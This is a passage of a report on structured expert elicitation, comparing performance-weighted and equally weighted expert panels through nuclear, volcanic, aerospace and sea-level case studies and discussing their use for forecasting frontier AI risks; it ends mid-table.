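With so few questions, luck strongly affects experts' weights. Suppose two experts are perfectly calibrated and equally informative, and so deserve equal weight. After ten independent questions, chance alone will give one of them at least twice the other's weight about 40% of the time. Moderately overconfident experts can also go undetected. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time will still miss at most two of ten answers about 38% of the time.

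Cooke and colleagues report an extreme case from an ice-sheet study with 20 experts and 16 test questions. When they calculated the weights from every possible set of 13 questions, eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to one.

More test questions help. The early advice was to use eight to ten, but Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15, based on practical experience. Ten are enough to identify an expert whose ranges miss the truth more often than not, which is useful because most experts turn out to be overconfident. In Cooke and colleagues' collection of panels since 2006, only 133 of 516 experts had a calibration score above 0.05.

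### Scoring old panels again

Analysts kept the experts' answers to test questions, so researchers can test how other weights would have performed. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, re-analysed 33 panels from 2006 to 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 test questions. They scored each combined distribution by multiplying its calibration and information scores. Performance weights beat equal weights on 32 of the 33 panels, and their score was typically 3.4 times as high.

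The exception was a panel of four on the effects of health insurance grants in Nebraska. The top-weighted expert had a calibration score of 0.03, while the equally weighted average scored 0.37. Averaging often makes up for experts' poor calibration, since one person's range covers what another's misses. Hanea and Nane found that 73% of individual experts in the older Delft panels scored below 0.05 on calibration, compared with fewer than 7% of the combinations, whether equally weighted or not.

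The figure of 32 out of 33 overstates how well performance weights do, because the analysts scored them on the same questions they had used to set them. A fair test needs outcomes that weren't used to set the weights, and these rarely arrive in time. Cooke and Goossens describe a partial exception, a study of Dutch office rents. Five staff of an investment firm answered test questions about city-wide rent indices and forecast the rents of the firm's own properties, and researchers checked those forecasts a year later. Over all 31 quantities, the performance-weighted distribution had a calibration score of 0.82, against 0.005 for equal weights, but the equally weighted medians were slightly closer to the actual values.

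### Holding some questions back

Without fresh outcomes, analysts usually use cross-validation, setting the experts' weights using some of the test questions and scoring the weighted combination on the rest. Colson and Cooke used about 80% of the questions to set the weights. For a panel with ten questions, there are 45 ways to choose eight, so they tried all 45, scored the combination on the two remaining questions each time, and averaged the results.

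| | Panels on which performance weights won | Typical score relative to equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Same questions, 33 panels | 32 | 3.4 times |
| Held-back questions, 33 panels | 26 | 1.4 times |
| Held-back questions, 49 panels | 42 | 1.6 times |

If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would do better on 26 or more of 33 panels only about one time in a thousand. The bottom row comes from *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020), which extended the analysis to 49 panels with 530 experts and 580 test questions.

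Performance weights scored higher overall on these held-back questions because they produced narrower ranges. Their calibration was slightly worse, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. A score that multiplies calibration by narrowness hides this trade-off, and the better choice depends on the decision. A company setting a budget may accept a range half as wide that is a little less reliable, while a regulator who worries mainly about the worst case may prefer the wider range.

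Performance weighting improves point forecasts less. As described earlier, combining experts' whole distributions with equal weights already improves greatly on averaging their best guesses. In Cooke and colleagues' data, performance weights reduced the typical remaining error by only about 12%, measured on the same questions used to set the weights.

Neither the number of experts nor the number of test questions made much difference to how much performance weights helped on held-back questions. Colson and Cooke found that the calibration of the best expert mattered most, with a correlation of 0.50 with the gain. In the larger set, the typical gain was 2.1 times in panels whose best expert scored above 0.5 on calibration and 1.2 times in the others. A small panel is therefore not an obstacle in itself, as long as it includes a well-calibrated expert.

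### Clemen's objection

Robert Clemen was the first to question how well Cooke's method performs on questions that weren't used to set the weights, in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008). He removed one test question at a time, set the weights on the others and predicted the missing one. Performance weights beat equal weights on only 9 of 14 panels, which could easily be chance.

Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, replied that removing a question favours the experts who answered it badly. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with two experts who forecast coin tosses. One always gives heads an 80% chance and the other 20%. After five heads and five tails they have done equally well, so they get equal weight and their combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert appears to have done four times as well, and the combined forecast gives the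 removed toss only a 32% chance of tails. Whichever toss is removed, the combined forecast for it shifts away from the actual result. Over all ten tosses, this makes the combination look about 90 times worse than it is.

Cooke's own test used the 13 panels with at least 16 usable test questions. He split each set of questions in half, set the weights on one half and scored them on the other, then did the reverse. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 20 of the 26 comparisons. The test sets were large enough to give some information about calibration, on which performance weights did better 13 times and worse 7 times, with 6 ties. But performance weights failed badly in some runs. In one, their calibration score was 0.0001, against 0.11 for equal weights.

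Cooke's answer to Clemen seems right. The bias also affects Colson and Cooke's later splits to some extent, and because it works against performance weights, the weights' advantage may be larger than Colson and Cooke reported. But neither side had many outcomes for the questions clients wanted answered, so the dispute is about how well performance on one set of test questions predicts performance on another set of the same kind.

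### Does weighting repay its cost?

In 2015 the psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argued that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits, mainly because nobody has a reliable and valid measure of real expertise to base them on. Cooke objected in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) that their evaluation had not used the large public record of expert performance. Bolger and Rowe answered that only experiments could settle whether unequal weights are useful.

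A later analysis addressed the first half of their objection, about reliability. If experts differed only by luck, shuffling the answers among a panel's members would make no difference. Cooke and colleagues tested this by building imaginary experts from randomly chosen answers within each panel, a thousand times for each of 49 panels. If only luck were involved, the real panel's average calibration score should have beaten 95% of its shuffled versions on two or three panels. It did so on 20, which shows that some people are consistently better than their colleagues at this kind of question.

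Validity is harder to establish. An expert who gives sensible ranges for last year's figures may have no special insight into events that have never happened, and shuffling answers to test questions can't show whether they do. Cooke and Goossens acknowledge that if differences in performance didn't persist beyond the test questions, this would "cast a long shadow" over performance weighting.

The work falls mainly on the organiser. Most of the Delft studies took one to three person-months, though many of those hours went on work that any careful elicitation needs, such as writing precise target questions. For an expert already making 150 estimates for a cyber risk model, 15 test questions add only a tenth to the workload. Even if the answers aren't used to weight the experts, they let the organiser check whether the equally weighted forecast is any good. Cooke and Goossens see no scientific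 objection to using equal weights when that check gives an acceptable result.

### Citations and standing

Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang, in *On the Performance of Social Network and Likelihood Based Expert Weighting Schemes*, concluded that citations, a measure of standing in the field, can't replace measured performance on test questions. When they weighted experts on the Delft panels by citations, the calibration of the resulting combination was sometimes unacceptably low.

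There is less evidence about experts' opinions of each other. Knowledge (XXG), a copy of a Wikipedia article, mentions a few studies in which experts' rankings of their colleagues correlated negatively with measured performance. The article calls the data sparse, and an encyclopedia's summary is weak support for such a striking claim. Job titles were no better a guide to performance in the study of Dutch rents, where the firm's two risk analysts had lower calibration scores than all three of its portfolio managers. One of the analysts also gave the narrowest ranges of the five. Five people are too few to prove much, but the result fits the IDEA protocol's advice not to choose experts by reputation.

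This doesn't mean that prominent people know less. Stating a range that contains the truth nine times out of ten is a separate skill from doing research, and people can become famous without practising it, so an AI company's chief scientist may well need the test more than a junior evaluator does.

### Test questions about frontier AI

Hanea and Nane sort test questions by whether they concern the same subject as the target or a neighbouring one, and by whether the answer already exists. They prefer predictions about the same subject, and regard past results from a neighbouring subject as a last resort. Suppose the target is how much next year's models will help novices with dangerous laboratory work. An organiser could use questions like these:

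| | Answer arrives soon after the session | Organiser already holds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject | What share of novices will finish the task in a trial that reports next month? | What share finished it in a trial whose results are still under embargo? |
| Neighbouring subject | What will a model due for release next month score on a biology benchmark? | What did an existing model score on an unpublished chemistry benchmark? |

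Unpublished results are a normal source of test questions. Hanea and Nane mention confidential reports of salmonella outbreaks in Dutch provinces as a possible source for a panel on future infections. In AI, government institutes and outside evaluators hold many unpublished results, and companies hold more. A trial with recruited participants is especially useful because it can supply several questions, such as the success rate with and without the model, the median time taken, and the share of people who gave up.

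Dated releases make convenient test questions because their outcomes become public, but the organiser should ask what a model will score at release, not just when it will be released. A release date may depend on a company's legal review or a competitor's announcement, which a virologist knows nothing about. In the Delft collection, a panel on space debris had to say how many tracked particles had entered orbit in each of various past years. The experts assumed that the number had grown steadily, but it had varied almost at random, and Cooke and Goossens judged that the experts had no relevant knowledge to apply.

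Test questions should also require reasoning. A question about a benchmark score that everybody has read only tests memory. General-knowledge questions don't work either, because performance on them doesn't predict performance in an expert's own field. Hanea and Nane add that the test should use the same format as the target questions, because in two studies, people who were good at stating ranges tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. A panel that combines machine learning with biology needs questions from both fields, or should be split into separate panels.

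Hanea and Nane advise the analyst to write the test questions with a couple of domain experts, who then can't serve on the panel. This is a problem if only seven people in the world are well informed about the topic, because it leaves at most five for the panel. The organiser could instead ask retired specialists, or people from a neighbouring field, to write the questions.

### From ordinary questions to catastrophes

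The closest precedent for judging extremes from ordinary results is a Dutch study of flood defences. Cooke and Goossens describe how 17 experts predicted the ratio of forecast to measured water levels. The test questions used water levels about two metres above the baseline, and the targets concerned levels more than 3.5 metres above it. Both asked for the same ratio and differed only in water level, so an expert who did well on the test questions would plausibly do well on the targets, although nobody could check.

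An organiser could copy this design for AI by testing experts on the damage from ordinary cyberattacks and then asking about very large ones. Going from ordinary attacks to a catastrophe is a much bigger step than going from two metres to 3.5, because water obeys the same physics at 3.5 metres, but a catastrophe may involve a capability that no model yet has or an attacker who has never tried before.

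The calibration score is also a poor test of very small probabilities, because it checks nothing beyond the 5% and 95% quantiles. Suppose an expert gives certain outcomes a one-in-a-thousand chance when they actually happen one time in a hundred. On fifteen independent questions, there is an 86% chance that no such outcome would occur, and the expert's error would not show. Yes-or-no questions don't solve this problem. Cooke proposed a version of the model for them, but according to Hanea and Nane, it needs many more test questions, has seen little use and should not be used in the same panel as questions about quantities.

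Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful knowledge, even on ordinary questions. In another Delft study, traders estimated at each day's close the next day's opening price on the Amsterdam stock exchange. They were very well calibrated, but their forecasts were no better than a simple historical average. An organiser should therefore include a simple trend line for benchmark scores as an extra member of any AI panel. If the experts can't beat it on the test questions, there is little point in debating how to weight them.

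Test questions are therefore most useful for the early steps of a risk model, such as how often an AI model completes a task or how many attackers try a given method, because results for these steps accumulate quickly. For the last steps, an expert's good test results are a reason to consider their argument, but a poor reason to give them 60% of the weight.

### When one company's staff already know the answers

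The classical model assumes that no expert knows the answers to the test questions. This is hard to ensure when the best questions come from a company whose employees sit on the panel. For example, all ten questions might concern unpublished results from company A that both panelists from the company have seen.

The first employee honestly gives the exact results as medians. All ten true values then count as falling in the second bin, and the calibration score is 0.001. Perfect knowledge is therefore scored as terrible calibration, and the employee loses nearly all weight. The second employee, who understands the scoring better, gives ranges that reach only one percentage point either side of the median and places them so that 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true values fall in the four bins. This earns the top calibration score and an information score of about 3.2, so the employee gets more than three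 times the weight of an equally well-calibrated outsider with an information score of 1.0. The organiser learns nothing about either employee's judgment.

The simplest precaution is to draw questions from several organisations and excuse each expert from the questions about their own. With five questions each from company A, company B and an outside evaluator, every panel member would answer at least ten. The shorter test makes everyone's scores somewhat less precise, because the standard software adjusts all the scores to match the expert who answered the fewest questions. The organiser would also need to ask each person which results they have seen, since people change jobs and evaluators often test several companies' models.

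Excusing employees from questions about their own company makes the test fairer, but the weights then reflect only their general judgment. If the target question is about company A's next model, an employee who has seen that model's test results may deserve more weight than their score gives them. In the worked panel, the first employee keeps 0.3% of the weight, so the 60% forecast has almost no effect on the combined forecast. The model's test result, if there is one, is still worth considering, even though the poor score is a good reason to distrust how narrow that employee's ranges are.

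## Engineering risk assessments

Long before frontier AI, engineers had to forecast rare disasters from the judgment of a few specialists. Many of those specialists worked for companies or agencies with a stake in the answer, and some of the evidence was secret. Engineers have usually weighted experts equally and focused on how the experts work together. In a few cases, we can now see how the forecasts turned out.

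### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, asked the engineer Norman Rasmussen to direct a study of reactor accidents. Earlier estimates of accident probabilities had been "wildly inconsistent", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser to the commission, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The study took three years, 60 people and about $4 million. By the time it finished, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had taken over as regulator.

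No commercial reactor had melted its core when the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimated the chance of it happening, so Rasmussen's team divided the accident into smaller failures. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a burst pipe, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of a system to the pumps, valves and human errors that could cause it. The team had failure records for pumps and valves, which let it calculate a probability for the whole accident. The study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with a stated uncertainty of a factor of five either way (1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000).

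The NRC then commissioned a review from seven people, including past critics and defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, endorsed the method but could not tell whether the 1 in 20,000 figure was too high or too low. They were certain the stated uncertainty was too small, but couldn't say by how much. They blamed sparse data, poor statistics and the study's treatment of common causes, which can make several safety systems fail together.

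Suppose either of two pumps can cool a reactor, and each fails one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000. But if 5% of each pump's failures come from something that disables both, such as a fire, the calculation becomes:

Chance that both fail = 0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0006

That is about 1 in 1,700, or six times the first answer. In March 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to electrical cables, disabling several safety systems at once. The operators improvised a way to keep the core cool. Lewis and colleagues cite this as an example of human adaptability, which Rasmussen's team could not quantify, so some of the study's errors overstated the risk and others understated it.

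The nuclear industry's reviewers thought the study was too pessimistic and its error bars too narrow. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, by the consulting firm Science Applications, concluded that the average was most likely 12 times too high and the error bars 13 times too small. *WASH-1400* (1981), named after the study's report number, cites a milder industry view that the uncertainty was perhaps understated, but not necessarily "greatly".

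In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. Ten weeks later, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. If US reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by then, the study's estimate implied a 2.5% chance of at least one core melt, and the top of its range implied 12%. We can't tell from one accident which number was right. The accident was more consistent with the study's ranking of causes, which included small leaks, unplanned shutdowns and human error as important contributors to the risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research priorities didn't reflect this ranking. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling.

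### How NUREG-1150 used its experts

The NRC's next large assessment, NUREG-1150, covered five nuclear plants and appeared in final form in 1990. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150* explains that the elicitation was designed in response to the Lewis review and to criticism of the first draft, which drew 55 sets of comments totaling about 800 pages. The NRC used expert panels only for quantities that were very uncertain, important to the result and not covered by widely accepted data.

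| Subject | Panels | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| How often accidents begin | 2 | 6 |
| How the melting core and the containment building behave | 4 | 14 |
| How much radioactive material escapes | 1 | 8 |

The NRC chose three to ten experts for each panel, based on their publications and other signs of expertise. Panels had a mix of members from industry, universities, and the NRC and its contractors. *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis* (Hora and Iman, 1989) lists diversity of opinion as one aim of the selection. Specialists in decision analysis taught the experts about overconfidence and had them practise on almanac questions. The experts then heard presentations, often lasting several days, from researchers, plant staff and other interested parties, and had one to four months to do their own calculations.

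At a final meeting, the experts explained their methods to each other but kept their numbers to themselves, because the NRC feared that people would shift their estimates towards the group's. An interviewer trained in elicitation and a technical specialist then questioned the experts, usually one at a time. Analysts turned the answers into probability distributions, averaged them with equal weights, and sent each expert's distribution back for checking. The NRC justified equal weights by citing studies in which simple averaging had performed best. Unlike a Delphi panel, this procedure lets experts learn from each other's reasoning without seeing the group's answer.

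The panels were less diverse than they might appear. Of the 52 panel members the NRC lists, ten worked at Sandia National Laboratories, which also carried out much of the risk analysis. Three of the ten members of the panel that judged how much pressure the containment buildings could withstand were from Sandia. Because the experts were weighted equally, Sandia employees had 30% of the weight on that panel. The pool of experts was also small enough that some people served repeatedly. For example, Robert Budnitz was a member of the Lewis review, sat on a NUREG-1150 panel, and then chaired the committee that wrote the best-known rules for using expert judgment about earthquakes.

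### The informed technical community

That committee was formed because two studies of earthquake hazard disagreed. In the 1980s, the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, funded by the NRC, used experts to estimate the hazard at 69 reactor sites. The Electric Power Research Institute, funded by nuclear utilities, did the same for 56 of them. *Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation* (Kotra, Lee and colleagues, 1996) reports that the two studies used essentially the same data but produced significantly different results, mainly because they combined their experts' judgments differently.

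Suppose four experts put the yearly chance of a certain level of shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is about 1 in 4,800, roughly twenty times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the fifth expert's estimate. Something similar happened at Livermore, where the estimates of one of the five ground-motion experts considerably raised the average hazard at many sites.

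The NRC, the Department of Energy and the utilities' institute then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). The committee asked analysts to represent the centre, body and range of what the informed technical community would believe. The centre is the best-supported estimate, the body is where most of the probability lies, and the range includes defensible views that few people hold. The "informed" community is hypothetical. It means all the relevant specialists, as if they had studied the site's data and taken part in the discussions.

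SSHAC set out four levels of study. In the simplest, one analyst reviews the literature, while in the most elaborate, a facilitator leads a panel of experts through several workshops. At these workshops, resource experts present data, and proponents argue for a particular model, often one they invented. Evaluators question them, consider every credible model and give each a weight. A scientist can be a proponent in one session and an evaluator in another, but must say which role they are in. The evaluators then explain their preliminary judgments to each other and revise them. Independent reviewers watch the whole process.

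The evaluators judge both what they believe themselves and what the wider informed community would believe. A geologist might give her own model 80% of the weight when stating her own view, but only 30% when estimating the community's. In 2012 the NRC replaced the term "informed community" with the range of "technically defensible interpretations", partly because the original phrase had confused people.

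### Ten experts on a volcano

The Department of Energy planned to bury nuclear waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. According to Kotra and colleagues, critics had accused the department of relying almost entirely on its own scientists and contractors. One of the hardest questions was whether a new volcano might break through the repository. To assess this, the department's contractor Geomatrix recruited ten experts and followed SSHAC's approach.

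Only a few small volcanoes had erupted nearby in roughly the past million years. The experts attended workshops and field trips together, but each built a separate model of where and how often eruptions would occur. They even had to decide whether a row of cones counted as one eruption or several. Geomatrix weighted the ten models equally and in 1996 reported an average chance of 1 in 67 million a year, with a 90% range from about 1 in 1.9 billion to 1 in 20 million.

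With equal weights, the spread of the combined distribution has two sources:

Variance of the combination = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

Geomatrix found significant disagreement among the ten experts, but most of the uncertainty came from the doubt each expert expressed individually. Relying on a single expert would therefore have left most of that uncertainty in place.

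The choice of average mattered more. Federal rules for the site let the department ignore events with less than one chance in 10,000 of happening over 10,000 years, which is 1 in 100 million a year. The mean was slightly above this cut-off, so the department had to work out what an eruption would do. The midpoint of the 90% range on a logarithmic scale, about 1 in 190 million a year, is below the cut-off. An organiser who sets a threshold for AI risk should therefore also say in advance which average they will compare with it.

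### Why engineers prefer equal weights

SSHAC wanted to represent the whole expert community, which an analyst would not do by giving most of the weight to the two experts with the best test scores. The committee also expected long discussion to even out what the experts knew, which leaves less reason to weight them differently. Another problem with weighting by test scores is that no test question resembles an eruption that might happen once in 67 million years. The facilitator could still depart from equal weights, for example if an expert refused to act as an evaluator and kept promoting one model.

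Supporters of performance weighting object that a fair and thorough procedure doesn't show that the resulting numbers are accurate. A hypothetical community can't be surveyed, so nobody can check whether a facilitator has misjudged it. If the real community is overconfident, as most experts are on test questions, then an accurate summary of its views will be overconfident too.

The objection is right about testing, but Cooke and Goossens accept that a panel that does well on the test can keep its equal weights. The volcano study would also have been hard to fix by reweighting, since its wide range came mostly from doubts that every expert shared. Kotra and colleagues, writing as NRC staff, argue that a flawed procedure will cast doubt on the conclusions, but that even a good one can't guarantee a regulator will accept them.

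### A test on a secret aircraft

The Australian Department of Defence combined both traditions when it had to forecast how many of a new type of aircraft it would lose in service. Australian forces had never flown the aircraft, which the published study calls the Skua. *Improving expert forecasts in reliability*, by Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues, describes how the department used the IDEA protocol with test questions. In one forecasting question, experts estimated how many Skuas Australia would lose through inexperienced crews if a foreign air force with a fleet of the same size had lost a given number for that reason. Experts answered 17 questions of this kind and 14 usable test questions, first by email and again during a two-day workshop, where they could revise their answers after discussing each question.

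Before the discussion, the typical expert's 90% ranges contained only 5 of the 14 true values. The equally weighted group's ranges contained 13, partly because they were about twice as wide. Neither experience nor self-rated expertise predicted who would do well. After the discussion, eight of the nine experts with usable answers had ranges that contained more true values, typically two or three more. The group's ranges still contained 13, as they had almost no room to improve.

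Performance weights made the group more precise in the first round. The weighted ranges also contained 13 of the 14 true values, but they were narrower than the equally weighted ones by 8 to 18% of the span of everyone's answers. This advantage shrank after the discussion, when all four versions of performance weighting scored lower than before and two fell below equal weights. Hemming and colleagues also tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them, which inflates the scores. With only nine experts and one set of questions, the clearest result is the department's large gain from averaging several people's answers instead of asking one person.

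The study also shows how secrecy and small numbers can damage an elicitation. The department invited 113 people and 20 finished, but the researchers had to exclude 11 of them from the main analysis because those 11 had looked up or already knew a source for a test question. Some had misread the instructions and opened links in the questionnaire. The university researchers who knew the method best couldn't read the questions until they had security clearances. By then the department had sent out ten test questions. Their format didn't match that of the real questions, which confused some of the experts. An AI company that runs its first elicitation entirely in-house could easily make the same mistakes.

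### The Space Shuttle

None of this helps if experts or their managers have a strong reason to want a low estimate. After the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the vehicle. Working engineers said about 1 in 100, while managers said about 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could fly a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expect to lose only one.

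The managers had been warned. A 1983 review for the US Air Force put the chance of a booster failure at about 1 in 35 per launch, based on the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets. The night before *Challenger* flew, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against launching in the cold, but their own managers overruled them.

A single outcome can be strong evidence when forecasts differ by orders of magnitude. *Challenger* was lost on the 25th Shuttle flight. The chance of losing a Shuttle within 25 flights was about 1 in 4,000 by the managers' estimate and 22% by the engineers', so the accident favoured the engineers' estimate by a factor of almost 900.

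But the engineers were also too optimistic. NASA's analysts later used knowledge from 30 years of flights to estimate that each early flight had carried about a 1 in 10 chance of disaster, and that the chance had fallen to about 1 in 90 by the end of the programme. On those figures, NASA was lucky to reach the 25th flight. The Shuttle flew 135 times, and two of those flights ended in disaster, or about 1 in 68.

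Feynman saw two possible explanations for the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. They may have been reassuring the government to protect their funding, or they may have sincerely believed the figure, which would mean they had hardly been listening to their engineers. We can't tell from this case whether incentives or ignorance produced the figure, and the two call for different remedies. The case does show that log-odds pooling can work badly when a forecaster has a stake in the answer. The plain average of the engineers' 1 in 100 and the managers' 1 in 100,000 is about 1 in 200, but the log-odds pool is about 1 in 3,100.

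### What carries over to AI

SSHAC's distinction between proponents and evaluators suits panels on frontier AI. On the five-person panel, the employees of companies A and B could act as proponents, presenting their evidence and arguing for their reading of it. People without a stake could act as evaluators and turn that evidence into probabilities. This would keep the employees' knowledge without averaging their preferences into the forecast. The evaluators would need to see confidential test results, so they would probably have to come from a government institute or sign a confidentiality agreement. Kotra and colleagues also hold that expert judgment is no substitute for data that somebody could reasonably collect, so a company that can run a trial shouldn't ask a panel to guess the result.

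The probabilities themselves carry over less well to AI. Reactor engineers could list the main ways a core might melt and look up how often each pump and valve failed. Jackson and colleagues argue that nobody can specify and bound the failures of frontier AI like this, because the systems are general-purpose and work in open-ended settings. Failures with a common cause are also likely to be a bigger problem for AI. For example, if a company uses one copy of a model to check another copy's work, both copies have the same defects.

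AI also changes too fast for this kind of study. NUREG-1150 describes five plants as they were in about March 1988, and the NRC published the final version more than two years later. The plants were still much the same by then, but an AI company would have replaced its best model several times in that time.

The NRC had decades of component data, but it still told readers to be cautious about any estimated risk at or below 1 in 10 million per reactor-year, because events that nobody had analysed might matter more. The equivalent limit for AI must be far higher, since analysts know much less about what they have left out. The NRC also named sabotage among the risks that it could not measure properly. Models of AI misuse usually start with a deliberate attacker, who can look for another way in after failing at one step.

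## Environmental risk assessments

Core melts and eruptions under Yucca Mountain almost never happen, so forecasters of these events can't learn much from outcomes. On the Caribbean island of Montserrat, scientists have been forecasting a volcano that does erupt, and they have been able to check many of their forecasts within a year.

### A weighted panel on Montserrat

The Soufrière Hills volcano covers a third of the island of Montserrat. It began erupting in July 1995, after lying dormant for about 400 years, and later destroyed the main town, Plymouth. In June 1997, a pyroclastic flow (an avalanche of hot gas and ash) killed nineteen people inside the exclusion zone. The island's population fell from about 12,000 to just over 4,000.

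In 1976, the authorities on Guadeloupe evacuated people for several months ahead of an eruption that never came, while the scientists argued among themselves in public. *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment* (Aspinall, 2006) traces the idea of using Cooke's classical model in volcanic crises to that dispute. Montserrat was the first volcanic emergency where scientists tried it.

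The organisers hastily wrote a small set of test questions in the first weeks of the crisis. These included the percentage of deaths pyroclastic flows had caused worldwide and the cost of a well-known evacuation. More than seventy scientists and technicians worked on the volcano over the next ten years, and nearly all of them took the test. The highest weight was 48,000 times the lowest.

Aspinall expected the people who relied on the forecasts to find a narrower spread of weights easier to accept. The software lets an analyst score the experts as if they had answered fewer questions, by multiplying the term 2N·I(s, p) in the calibration formula by a fraction. Using one third cut the ratio of highest to lowest weight from 48,000 to 27.

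The same adjustment has a large effect on the five-person panel. With the fraction set at one third, the calibration scores of company A's first employee and the first outside evaluator differ by a factor of less than six, down from more than 400. The employee's weight rises from 0.3% to 10%, and the panel's forecast rises from 27% to 34%, close to the 36% from equal weighting. An analyst can therefore use the fraction to set the weights almost anywhere between strongly performance-based and nearly equal, and should choose it before seeing how it affects the forecast.

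On Montserrat, the smaller fraction also widened the combined ranges, because it gave more weight to people with poor scores. Aspinall saw some merit in this, since the wider ranges showed how uncertain the whole group was.

### How the volcano forecasts turned out

*Risk assessment case history* (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015) describes how the scientific advisory committee used these methods. About every six months, its members reviewed the observatory's measurements and computer models, then gave probabilities for 10 to 30 scenarios, usually for the following year. The analysts fed the weighted answers into simulations of how many people might die. Discover Montserrat's *Increased Volcanic Activity Unlikely in the Coming Year, Says Scientific Advisory Committee* (2022) lists seven members, about as many experts as might be available for questions about frontier AI.

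In one forecast, the committee put the chance that the next significant development would be new lava, within a year, at 34%, with a range from 6% to 66%. Aspinall (2013), in *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation*, reports the scores for 110 such forecasts, using a version of the Brier score that compares forecasters with a baseline:

Brier skill score = 1 − (Brier score of the forecast) / [o(1 − o)]

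Here o is how often the event happens overall. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast no better than the baseline scores zero or less.

| | Forecasts | Better than the baseline | No better, or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 110 | 84 (76%) | 26 (24%) |
| Scenarios that could kill people | 75 | 61 (81%) | 14 (19%) |

Both accounts give 83% for the life-critical forecasts, but 61 out of 75 is 81%. The 14 failures included some important life-threatening scenarios. Aspinall and Wadge add that no hazard had surprised the scientists or been larger than the scenarios allowed for, and that the volcano had killed nobody since June 1997.

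This record is better than that of most expert panels, but the test was lenient. Suppose an event happens 20% of the time, so the baseline score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 30% gets a Brier score of 0.09 and counts as a success, even though a forecast of 20% would have scored better, at 0.04. The 110 forecasts also overlap, since the committee met every six months to forecast the next twelve, so one year with little violence can make a dozen forecasts about violence look accurate at once.

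The scores also can't show whether the weights helped, because they compare the committee with a baseline, not with an equally weighted committee. They don't show whether the members improved with practice either, because Aspinall and Wadge give only overall totals. The members did have the conditions they would need to learn, since they had used the same method on the same volcano since 1997 and usually found out the answers within a year.

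Even on Montserrat, the committee could learn little about the accuracy of its forecasts for the worst scenarios. If a huge explosion has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is an 84% chance of seventeen years without one. If the yearly chance is 3%, there is still a 60% chance. Seventeen quiet years therefore do little to show whether 1% or 3% is the better forecast, although the second implies three times as many explosions.

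### Ice sheets and the year 2100

Most people who forecast end-of-century sea levels will die before anyone can score their forecasts. In *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise*, Bamber and Aspinall (2013) asked 26 leading experts about the ice sheets of Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica. Fourteen answered in 2010, and thirteen of them answered the same eleven main questions again in 2012.

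Bamber and Aspinall weighted the experts with the classical model but had only four test questions, which they acknowledge was fewer than ideal. An expert whose 90% ranges missed two of the four answers, with one answer above its range and one below, could still get a calibration score of 0.25, when the best possible score was 0.84.

The weights made a large difference to whether the panel judged the recent loss of ice to be a long-term trend or a natural fluctuation. In 2010, the equally weighted panel gave a long-term trend a probability of about 60%, and the weighted panel gave it 34%. By 2012, the weighted figure had risen to 50%, while the equally weighted one had barely changed. Bamber and Aspinall concluded that the experts were collectively very unsure. Because the test was so short, that conclusion seems more trustworthy than any of the percentages.

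To estimate the total rise, they first combined the experts' estimates of how fast melting ice would be raising the sea in 2100. The median was 5.4 millimetres a year and the 95th percentile was 17.6. They then assumed that the rate would climb in a straight line from 0.9 millimetres a year in 2010, and calculated a median rise of 29 centimetres by 2100 and a 95th percentile of 84. If the rate instead rose with the square of the elapsed time, slowly at first and quickly later, the same 17.6 millimetres a year would imply a rise of only about 58 centimetres.

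The combined results of the two surveys had a correlation of 0.988, which Bamber and Aspinall took as a sign of robustness. Repeating a survey can show that experts are consistent, but not that they are right. The repeat was still useful because it showed that the experts had become more worried about the worst case. Their upper limit for West Antarctica had risen from 10.5 to 16.9 millimetres a year, while their central estimate had hardly changed.

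### The dispute over the upper tail

Two Dutch climate scientists, de Vries and van de Wal (2015), objected to how the study had produced its high-end figure. In *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise*, they argued that the weighted average hid how strongly the experts disagreed, and that a few people with very high estimates and high weights had largely determined the result for Antarctica. They also showed how much the results depended on choices made after the experts had given their estimates. The experts gave three quantiles for each ice sheet, but the curve that Bamber and Aspinall fitted through them also requires a lowest possible value, which nobody had asked the experts for.

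| Treatment of the experts' answers | 95th percentile of the rise by 2100 |
|---|---|
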